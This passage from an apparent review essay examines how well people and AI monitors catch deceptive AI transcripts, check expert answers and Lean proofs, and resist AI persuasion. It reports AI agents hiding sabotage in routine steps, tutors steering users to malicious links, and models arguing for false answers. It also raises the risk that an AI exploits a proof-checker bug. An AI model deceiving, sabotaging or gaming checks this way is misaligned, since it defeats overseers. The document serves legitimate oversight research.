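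The AI's score also came from a vote, using GPT-5-mini's most common answer from 20 attempts at each question. That score is most naturally compared with the human vote, while a single person should be compared with a single AI response. Twenty samples from one model probably share many errors, so the AI may gain less from voting than 20 people would. But the samples are cheap, and anyone using the model as a monitor could collect them too.

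Majority voting did not improve human accuracy on Web of Lies. If three raters who are each right 73.3% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 82% of the time, about as often as the AI. The actual vote was right 73.3% of the time, so the raters must often have misjudged the same conversations.

Human scores on SHADE-Arena differ more between the two studies than between individual crowdworkers and majority votes within either study. Individuals scored 12 points higher in the later experiment and majority votes 19 points higher, although both teams recruited from the same pool. Xu and colleagues scored only 64 of their 106 transcripts because they used the rest to set up their methods, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The instructions and interface had changed, and the later group worked in the summer of 2026, when any AI tools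 they consulted would have been better. Shi and colleagues do not know how many of their raters used the internet. Crowdworkers therefore appear worse than a coin toss at this task in the first result and somewhat better than one in the second.

Panel size can also distort a comparison between two groups of people. Shi and colleagues found that one of their unassisted groups averaged 7.26 answers per question on a set of factual questions, compared with about 3.15 in the assisted groups, because they had mistakenly included data from an earlier round. The larger panel voted more accurately, which made AI assistance look harmful when it was not. The team removed the extra answers and reported the mistake as a warning to others.

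### Transcripts that had already fooled someone

Most of the transcripts showed deception: 64 of the 100 in Hidden Agenda, 67 of the 100 in Web of Lies and 71 of the 106 in SHADE-Arena. Someone who called every SHADE-Arena transcript suspicious would have been right 67% of the time, well ahead of both the crowdworkers and GPT-5-mini in the first experiment, so an accuracy of 57.8% is little evidence of skill. The same strategy would be useless for monitoring real agents, which are mostly honest, because it would flag every job.

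The false approval rate can also be roughly estimated. If the scored transcripts had the same mix of deceptive and innocent runs as the full set, people who were right 43.8% of the time must have approved between 35% of the deceptive runs, if they wrongly flagged every innocent one, and 84%, if they cleared every innocent one. Either rate would worry a company that relied on them, but the range is too wide to say how badly they did.

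The researchers selected transcripts in a way that made the task harder for people. They counted a Hidden Agenda conversation as deceptive only if the original user had done what the tutor was secretly steering them to do. In Web of Lies, the original user had to have abandoned a correct answer or lost considerable confidence in it. Every deceptive conversation in these two sets had therefore worked on one person, but none was selected for having fooled GPT-5-mini. The crowdworkers had an advantage over the original users because they were told to look for something suspicious. Still, people would probably do better on a random sample of attempted deceptions, which would include clumsy ones.

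The SHADE-Arena labels raise a different problem because they can count a failed sabotage attempt as innocent. Xu and colleagues called a run deceptive if the agent completed both the routine job and the harmful one, and innocent if it completed only the routine job. An auditor who noticed a failed attempt and rightly called it suspicious would then lose a point.

### Where people and the AI disagreed

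People and GPT-5-mini tended to miss different things. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini noticed technical threats such as disguised links. In SHADE-Arena, people caught behavior that resembled everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini caught sabotage hidden in routine steps, such as allocating the wrong amount of money, which a reader finds only by checking each action against the instructions.

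These differences mean that combining the human vote with the AI could beat either alone. Someone who always knew whether to believe the human vote or the AI would have scored 79.7% on SHADE-Arena and 93.3% on each of the other two tests. But Xu and colleagues found no practical way to choose. They tried using the model's confidence, but on the deception tests it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

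Across all 952 scored items, including those on knowledge and reasoning, the best way of combining human and AI answers was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the AI alone, a gain of four items. The AI was wrong and the human vote right on 85 items (8.9%), but the method sent only nine of those to people. A third of the 85 came from deception tests, which made up less than a fifth of all items. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed, so the four-item gain is not evidence that combining the answers helps.

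The human vote and Sonnet also made different mistakes on the insider trading reports in Liar's Bench. The human vote scored higher overall because Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that the human vote cleared, while the human vote wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet cleared. But the human vote missed four deceptive reports that Sonnet caught and caught none that Sonnet missed, so an overseer who replaced Sonnet with the human vote would have let more lies through.

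### What help did for crowdworkers

Xu and colleagues next selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and tested two kinds of assistance, the first with 46 people and the second with 59. The first group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 scored items, accuracy rose from 28.4% for people working alone to 38.3% with this assistance, just above the AI's 37.7%.

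Most of the gain came from people adopting the AI's correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The benefit was also smaller for majority votes of three, whose accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%. A single crowdworker would thus have gained nearly as much from voting with two others as from the AI's suggestions.

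Only 17 of the 122 items were about deception. On these, the majority vote was right nine times without help and 13 times with it, while the AI alone was right 14 times. Seventeen items are too few to measure the effect of help on detecting deception. But they illustrate a problem with the model's confidence. These were supposed to be its most doubtful cases, yet it scored 82% on them, compared with 73% on the deception tests as a whole.

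The second kind of assistance split each question into parts. GPT-5-mini answered the parts where its confidence was high, passed the others to a person, and combined the answers into a final one. This worked well for factual questions that require several searches, but it got all 17 deception items wrong. The model had split up the topic of the conversation and dropped the question of whether the assistant was being deceptive. It turned one chat, in which a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, into ten questions about gardening. It turned a case of secret payments into 14 questions about spreadsheets and payment checks, and answered all of them itself.

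A score of zero for this "assisted" group is therefore almost no evidence of what assisted people can do. Shi and colleagues had their model state the purpose of the task and explain how each part related to it. With this form of assistance, the majority vote's score on SHADE-Arena rose from 61.0% to 71.7%, the same as Gemini's own score. On Liar's Bench, the assisted vote scored 48.0%, five points above Gemini, but an unassisted vote had already scored four points above Gemini.

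Listing several possible answers did not reliably prompt people to question the AI. Shi and colleagues showed people Sonnet's candidate answers on Liar's Bench. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of those who chose from the list picked the right one.

### People judging people

Psychologists have studied lie detection for much longer, though mostly with human liars. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of truths but 47% of lies, so their false approval rate was 53%.

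People tend to believe what others say, which psychologists call truth bias, and this limits how much a majority vote helps detect lies. If three people each recognize 47% of lies and 61% of truths, and err independently, their majority recognizes about 45% of lies and 66% of truths. The vote raises overall accuracy by about two points but catches slightly fewer lies. An overseer who wants to catch more lies would do better to act whenever any of the three is suspicious, though this would also produce more false alarms.

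The 54% baseline was also measured under particular conditions. Bond and DePaulo included only studies in which people judged strangers after a brief encounter, without training or technical aids. The judges relied on the speaker's words and manner and could not check other evidence, such as a receipt or a witness. People who saw only a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those who had both picture and sound. In experiments that tested the effect of familiarity, having seen the speaker before raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%.

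Language models have not consistently done better under similar conditions. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock tested people and models up to GPT-4. The people were right 50% to 53% of the time and judged 59% to 64% of messages to be true, while the models judged 67% to 99% to be true. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose best accuracy was 57.7%. Unlike the earlier models, Gemini was more inclined than people to call a statement a lie, and it was much less accurate than people, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*.

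MSUToday (2025), a news site of Michigan State University, describes these studies as having more than 19,000 "AI participants". These were personas played by one small model that is now long out of date. They were not separate judges, as 19,000 people would be, so their number adds little evidence about AI in general.

PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* reports that software that looks for patterns in written statements can detect lies far better than people can. In the experiment it describes, people who could overrule such a system's verdicts made its results worse, apparently because they were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. Crowdworkers who read transcripts of AI assistants may feel less of that reluctance, since a wrong accusation harms nobody. But on the insider-trading reports, people cleared both honest and dishonest assistants more often than Sonnet did,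 which looks much like truth bias.

### Who would count as an expert?

Hiring professional lie catchers instead of crowdworkers would hardly have changed the results for human liars. Bond and DePaulo found no significant advantage for experts over laypeople. Another review from 2006, covering 108 studies, found that police officers, judges, psychologists and other professionals were 55.5% accurate and everyone else 54.2%. Neither experience nor confidence was related to accuracy. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* gives a higher figure of about 59% for trained forensic professionals.

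*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests whether people miss lies because they watch for the wrong signs or because there are too few reliable signs. An earlier analysis of 158 possible signs points towards the second explanation, since most were unrelated to lying and the rest were generally only weakly related to it. Years of practice cannot teach a detective to read signs this weak, and a detective who never learns which suspects were lying gets little useful practice anyway.

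Training can help people detect deception when the text contains cues to it. *Developing an 'Insider Language Index' as a composite measure* describes an experiment in which readers judged written messages at chance level. Accuracy rose to 68% when researchers first told readers which kinds of words mattered. This single result may not carry over to other liars or other texts, but the gain is larger than the one that a police career seems to bring.

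The record of an AI agent's work often contains much better evidence than a stranger's face does. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the transcript shows the transfer, and a reader can compare it with the instructions. The useful expert is someone who knows the work, such as an accountant for payments or a security engineer for suspicious code. Xu and colleagues tested only laypeople and acknowledge that experts might have done very differently.

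Specialists would probably make the most difference on SHADE-Arena, where people missed the kind of sabotage that auditors look for, and where three minutes is very little time for an audit. On Hidden Agenda, they might recognize the technical threats that laypeople overlooked. They would have less to add on Web of Lies, because its questions are factual and the crowdworkers could already search the web. Liar's Bench is closest to the old experiments, since the judge has to decide whether a message is a lie. Both the crowdworkers and the AI models scored below 50% on it.

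## Checking expert-level answers: specialists, fallible answer keys and proof checkers

Experience barely helps people tell when a stranger is lying, but it helps a great deal on tasks that require specialist knowledge. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. According to Artificial Analysis' directory of AI tests, *All evaluations*, PhD-level experts scored 65% on it, while skilled non-experts scored 34% even with web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so general ability and web search together added only nine points.

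An AI system can therefore be "above human level" on GPQA and still be well below a specialist. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 59.5%, 25 points above the outsiders and five below the specialists. The best models have since outscored both groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.45% on the hardest 198 questions, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). The company has stopped running the test on new models because it no longer separates them.

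These scores measure skill at answering questions, not at checking answers. Even a person who knows the right answer may approve a solution that reaches it by bad reasoning.

### Finding the flaw in a long solution

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested answer-checking directly with *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of long solutions in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban in which experts had marked the errors. A person or model first judges whether a solution is correct and then names the flaw. A separate AI model decides whether this is the flaw the experts described.

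The longer version, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), explains where the flaws came from. For the science solutions, GPT-4 drafted wrong answers to GPQA Diamond questions. Twenty experts, 17 of them with relevant PhDs, then revised most of the drafts so that a non-expert with internet access would struggle to see the error. GPT-4 also inserted bugs into programs, and the researchers kept the bugs that test cases confirmed.

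GPT-4 itself made the errors in the medical exam answers. The researchers chose 319 questions so that its answer disagreed with the official key on 80% of them. Two clinicians reviewed each answer, taking a median of 29 minutes. Experts in law, surgery and Lojban reviewed AI-written arguments sentence by sentence. These experts included six licensed US attorneys and a former chair of the committee that defines Lojban.

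| Material | Human baseline | People named the flaw | Best AI model named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | One clinician | 34.4% | 80.4% |
| Arguments about code | Programmers | 59.6% | 76.8% |
| Law, by sentence | One attorney | 58.7% | 81.9% |
| Lojban, by sentence | One expert | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| Surgery, by sentence | Majority vote of three clinicians | 84.6% | 81.9% |

The models date from the first half of 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

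The table's two medical results are very different. On exam answers, a single clinician scored 46 points below the best model, while on surgery, three clinicians voting together matched it. Pooling may explain some of the difference, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that several clinicians might have scored higher than one on the exam answers. But the researchers had deliberately picked exam questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and the surgery result is based on only 39 flawed sentences.

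Most of the clinicians were general practitioners in the UK, but the questions came from US medical exams. The clinicians' answers matched the official key only 51% to 59% of the time, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that differences between British and American practice may be one reason. American specialists would be a fairer comparison group for an American exam. The exam questions had also been public for years, so the models may have seen the key.

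The single clinician in the study accepted 92% of the correct exam answers but also accepted flawed ones, with a false approval rate of 56%. Someone who accepts an answer outright can't name its flaw, which probably explains most of the 34.4% score.

Programmers who judged whole programs accepted about 2% of the faulty ones, while Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 30% to 48% in ten minutes. The programmers had to support each verdict with test cases. They were also checking for bugs that GPT-4 had inserted on request, whereas Wen and colleagues' model had been trained to pass the kind of tests that people write in a hurry.

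When an argument reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons, programmers named the flaw in 26.4% of cases and the best model did so in 40.1%. These low scores partly reflect disagreement among the programmers about what was wrong. Still, an overseer who checks only the conclusion would approve all of these arguments.

For the science and mathematics solutions, the "expert baseline" in the study's charts comes from OpenAI's o3 model, not from people. The researchers gave o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked it for the first error. It agreed with the experts on 78.5% of the science flaws, compared with 69.1% for the best model without the correct solution. The study did not ask specialists to find these errors unaided, so it has no checking score to compare with specialists' 65% on GPQA.

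### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

Some problems span more fields than any one specialist knows. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but able to rule out cardiovascular disease. Yin and colleagues propose using such partial judgments to measure an AI system's accuracy without anyone having to know all the right answers.

In their scheme, each answer option belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the researcher picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. If the specialist says yes, the researcher has the right answer; otherwise, the researcher can rule out one option.

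A four-option question has three wrong answers, and the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of them. When the AI answers wrongly, it therefore picks the ruled-out option one time in three. If the AI picks the ruled-out option on 10% of these questions, it must be wrong on about 30% of them. In general, if each question has *K* options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one on a share *q* of questions, its estimated accuracy is (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

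This method is better for grading an AI system than for catching its mistakes because, by the same arithmetic, one specialist's "no" exposes only a third of the wrong answers. Each "no" also provides little information. If an AI is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, a researcher needs about 3.9 such judgments to match the precision of one full answer. Yin and colleagues also tested an AI on sorting Japanese company reports into 16 industries, where it was right only about 20% of the time and the formula gives about 71 judgments.

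No cardiologist took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' judgments from answers they already knew, so they tested only the statistical method. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies the effect of those mistakes. If 5% of the ruled-out options were correct, and these mistakes were independent of the AI's, the estimate for the AI in the four-option example would fall from 70% to 61%. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling such errors, but the scheme still requires questions with a fixed list of options.

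### When the AI is right and the key is wrong

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered experts who made mistakes. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less without AI, while experts in neighboring fields would need considerably longer. Each calculation had a numerical answer that was hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

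Astra at first seemed to have failed on several more problems. When the researchers went back to the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

If nobody had rechecked the official answers, their errors would have counted against the AI. If five of the 50 had been wrong, for example, a perfect system would have scored 90%, and a physicist who correctly approved all its answers would have appeared to approve five wrong ones. Any measured false approval rate therefore depends on how accurate the answer key is.

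Rechecking only the answers on which the AI and the specialist disagree cannot reveal a mistake they share. They are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance when the answer is a long decimal, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes a shared mistake more plausible.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that some models may have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. But no group of physicists took the test, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's. The study shows that specialists made mistakes on problems they had contributed, and that they could find those mistakes once the AI's answer gave them a reason to look.

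Older answer keys have similar problems. On 97 of the 319 medical exam questions in *FindTheFlaws*, neither clinician chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside as unreliable. Their science experts also disputed seven of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Gemini's score of 95.45% corresponds to nine wrong answers, so if most of those were on disputed questions, it might have answered nearly all the undisputed ones correctly.

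### Seventeen million lines in a day

Mathematicians can sometimes check an AI's work without an answer key. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge released a four-page note and source code for Lean, a proof assistant, but no paper.

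The code was about 17 million lines long. One person reading a line a minute, roughly the pace assumed earlier for OpenAI's contractors, would need about 140 years of full-time work to finish it. The next day, people who work on Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

They could do so because Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. This check requires no insight into the proof, and its result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

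*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) addresses four questions that a mathematician had published nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). The questions are whether the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof is valid.

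Dozens of people reported compiling the code. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers, accepted the proof. One independently written checker took about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

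*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and two kernels found no errors. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Six kernels accepted it after five hours.

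Checking programs can have bugs too. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this unasked, but the possibility is a good reason to use several checkers written by different people. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided the underlying set theory is consistent.

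Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's models therefore helped find the proof, write one of its checkers and run the checks. This would be a serious weakness if Claude's report were the only evidence for the outcome, but anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the programs, and many people did.

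An expert's ability to check an answer can depend on their hardware as well as their knowledge. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to examine 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician's own machine ran out of memory. The mathematician declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

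### What people still have to read

A proof checker guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that the checker cannot establish that the statement is the intended one.

The difference between a formal statement and the intended theorem can be easy to miss. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no whole numbers greater than zero satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version looks right, but Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero makes it false. That error would at least stop anyone from proving the statement. Accidentally adding a condition that no number can meet is more dangerous, because the theorem then applies to no numbers and the checker will accept a trivial proof of it.

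The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case for a proof checker. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib. The experts had to examine only a short statement and its definitions, and Lean could check the 17 million lines of the proof.

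Other theorems require people to read much more. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. About 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and AI wrote both the proof and those definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

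People can also assume that a check covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its AI-generated mathematics papers. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them, or 13%, does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that the main theorem had been proved would have been wrong about those papers, even if all the code was valid.

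A proof can also pass a valid check without anyone understanding it. Rubinstein's draft guide to the Riemann proof is 265 pages long and still depends on 13 unproved hypotheses and on results taken from the Lean code. People have checked the proof well enough to rely on the theorem, but they can't yet follow the whole argument in ordinary mathematics.

Most of what overseers judge has no formal statement to check. Nobody has axioms for deriving the best treatment for a patient or whether a tutor's advice was manipulative. Software can be partly checked this way. A proof checker could confirm that a program divides an insurance premium by 365, but someone who knows insurance has to say whether that is the right calculation.

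Experts can dispute an answer even when a formal test has confirmed it. The Lojban questions in *FindTheFlaws* asked which of two sentences was grammatical, and a computer program had verified the right answer to each. One of the two expert reviewers objected to 18 of the 48 questions, arguing that neither sentence was correct. The other explained that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking certain rules makes a sentence ungrammatical.

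## Persuasion against ordinary people: crowdworkers, cash bonuses and Reddit users

A proof checker can't verify most answers, so people often have to weigh arguments, and an AI that argues well could persuade them to accept a wrong answer. Early persuasion experiments used whoever was available online as the human baseline. Later ones offered prizes or compared AI with people who argue for fun.

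### Written arguments and ten-minute debates

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic asked people to write arguments of about 250 words for claims such as "emotional AI companions should be regulated". It assigned three writers to each of 56 claims and promised a bonus to the most persuasive writer. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated it again. The human arguments changed opinions the most, but their lead over the arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant.

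Claude's score was an average over four prompts. The one that let the model make up facts and sources was the most persuasive across the models. So the study compared an average writer with an average prompt, whereas a real campaign would use the best of each. Anthropic acknowledges that experts in persuasion might have outperformed both its models and its writers.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied live debates rather than written arguments. They matched 900 Prolific workers in the United States with each other or with GPT-4 to debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The workers earned about $3 for roughly 16 minutes, whether or not they changed anyone's mind. The researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible, but assigned their side at random and let each person debate only once.

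In half of the debates, the opponent also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between people. This means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time when they were not tied (1.812/2.812). Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be due to chance. People who received the facts did no better than people who didn't, but they had no extra time to read them.

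The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim after finding a calculation error (p = 0.07, not 0.04). The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat these human debaters, but not that the data made it more persuasive.

The human comparison was also a low bar. Except when they faced GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to finish the debate more committed to the side they had been told to argue. On average, the human persuaders did not bring their opponents closer to their own side. Having to defend a view they didn't hold was probably not the main reason, because GPT-4 with personal data kept its lead when the researchers counted only opponents who agreed with their assigned side. That smaller sample gives a very imprecise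 estimate, though, with an advantage between 6% and 367%.

### A quiz with money on both sides

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave persuaders a financial reason to succeed and listeners a reason to resist. Of the 1,242 people recruited through Prolific, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a ten-question quiz: 354 with a human persuader, 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 180 alone.

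Every question had two possible answers. Some were ordinary trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented one (did Edvard Munch paint *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*?), and some asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders knew the right answer or, for forecasts, the recent trend. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They had two to three minutes per question to chat and answer, and nobody was allowed to search the web.

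| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all questions | – | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Compliance when steered towards the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Compliance when steered towards the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Correct answers when steered towards the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when steered towards the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

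Compliance is the share of answers that matched what the persuader was arguing for. Someone who ignored the persuader would still comply about half the time, because the persuader's side was assigned at random. Human persuaders therefore raised compliance about 10 points above this 50% baseline and Claude raised it about 17.5, so Claude's 7.6-point lead means it had nearly 1.8 times as much influence.

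Claude led by 3.5 points when steering people towards the truth and by 10.3 when steering them away from it. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because most people already knew the right answer and honest persuaders could add little. When Liu and colleagues dropped the questions that nearly everyone answered correctly without help, Claude's lead in truthful persuasion was no longer significant, but its lead in deceptive persuasion stayed close to ten points.

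The deceptive questions most closely resemble oversight, because the quiz takers could earn money by spotting a false argument. Claude's false arguments lowered their accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as people's did. But with a search engine, which real overseers usually have, the quiz takers could have checked most of the trivia in seconds.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also faded. It was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The human persuaders' success rate did not change, while Claude's fell, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders saw no such drop.

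The quiz takers seem to have learned on their own to distrust Claude, since nobody had told them which answers were right. That is encouraging for oversight, but Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time here. An overseer whose AI misleads them once in a hundred answers would get far fewer chances to learn.

In a follow-up, 374 people took a similar quiz with DeepSeek v3 and 185 took it alone. There were no new human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using the two kinds of question that both quizzes shared. Compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with people, not a significant difference. DeepSeek was significantly better only at deception (34.7% against 28.2%). Comparing across experiments is risky because the two groups of quiz takers may have differed for reasons unrelated to the persuader. Even so, the claim that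 AI beats paid persuaders held overall for only one of the two models.

### What a £10 prize buys

The human persuaders earned £5 for about half an hour, and the 50 most successful of the 354 received another £10. That bonus was worth an average of £1.41 per persuader. It was worth half as much to quiz takers with a persuader, since 708 people competed for 50 bonuses.

Luck weakened the incentive further. Quiz takers followed human persuaders 85% of the time towards right answers and 35% of the time towards wrong ones. An average persuader who drew seven truthful questions and three deceptive ones could expect 70% compliance, while one who drew three truthful and seven deceptive could expect 50%. Each persuader also met only one quiz taker, who might be stubborn or trusting.

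The human persuaders don't seem to have made a great effort. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, and sent about two messages, the required minimum. One person, asked to argue that Darwin did not sail on the *Beagle*, claimed that the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favorite breed of dog. Claude said that it was HMS *Endeavour* and explained how people had come to confuse the two. Claude's story was just as false, but it named a real ship and would be harder for a layperson to dismiss.

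Making people write more might not have closed the gap with Claude. When Liu and colleagues analyzed several features of the chats together, length did not significantly explain Claude's lead, but Claude's use of words like "absolutely" and "completely" explained part of it. Human persuaders hedged more, but a few minutes of coaching could teach them to sound certain, so this advantage may be easy to copy.

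The experiment had no group of persuaders without a prize, so it cannot show whether the prize made a difference. In the fact-checking experiments described earlier, bonuses barely improved people's accuracy. A bonus can discourage laziness, but it doesn't give a crowdworker more knowledge or practice. These persuaders were better motivated than Salvi and colleagues' debaters, but they are still a weak baseline for any claim about what people can do. A stronger lay baseline would use only persuaders who had studied the questions beforehand, tried their arguments on several quiz takers, and done well.

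### Reddit users and the 99th percentile

People on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". The people who reply are unpaid, choose subjects that interest them and take as long as they like, so this human sample is self-selected. It includes both hobbyists who have earned dozens of deltas and people who quickly write a single line.

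OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* uses replies from the Reddit forum as a human baseline. Hired evaluators rated the persuasiveness of human and AI replies from 1 to 5. OpenAI then gave each model a percentile, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reply from the model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI reserves "clear superhuman performance" for scores well above the 95th percentile.

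This kind of percentile doesn't measure the size of the difference. If every human reply scored 3 and every AI reply scored 3.1, the AI would be at the 100th percentile with a lead of only 0.1 points. The percentile also compares the AI with one random human reply, but someone who posts an opinion may get many. An AI reply at exactly the 85th percentile would beat the best of ten randomly chosen human replies only about 20% of the time (0.85 to the tenth power). The evaluators also rated arguments about somebody else's opinion, so a reply could score highly without changing anyone's mind.

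*Can AI Change Your View*, an experiment by University of Zurich researchers, counted deltas instead. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies on the forum without telling its users (*Can AI Change Your View*, 2025).

 They commented on 1,061 posts and analyzed the 478 that the original posters had not deleted.

| Source of the replies | Replies that earned a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
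|---|---|---|---|
| AI with inferred personal data | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| AI with the post only | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human users | 2.7% | – | – |

These percentiles rank the AI's success rate against those of individual users who had commented at least 30 times in a year. The "experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. *Can AI Change Your View* describes the top score as approaching a threshold that experts associate with existential risk from AI. Yet 82% of the replies that produced that score earned no delta. The third version of the AI succeeded half as often as the first, but ranked only about ten points lower among all users.

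The percentiles are high partly because deltas are rare. At the average rate, a user who posted 30 comments in a year would earn fewer than one delta, and a user who earned three would rank above the third version. Unlike ordinary users, the AI also had another model to pick the best of the 16 drafts it wrote for each post. A closer comparison would be a person who wrote several drafts and asked a friend to choose one.

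Still, this is better evidence of persuasion than a rating by a hired evaluator. The posters were discussing their own opinions, did not know they were in an experiment, and awarded the AI's replies three to six times as many deltas as human replies. But they had come to a forum for people willing to change their minds, and an overseer would probably be harder to persuade.

### An average over very different people

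*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, including Salvi and colleagues' debates and the quiz with Claude, with 17,422 participants in total. The meta-analysis found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (g = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

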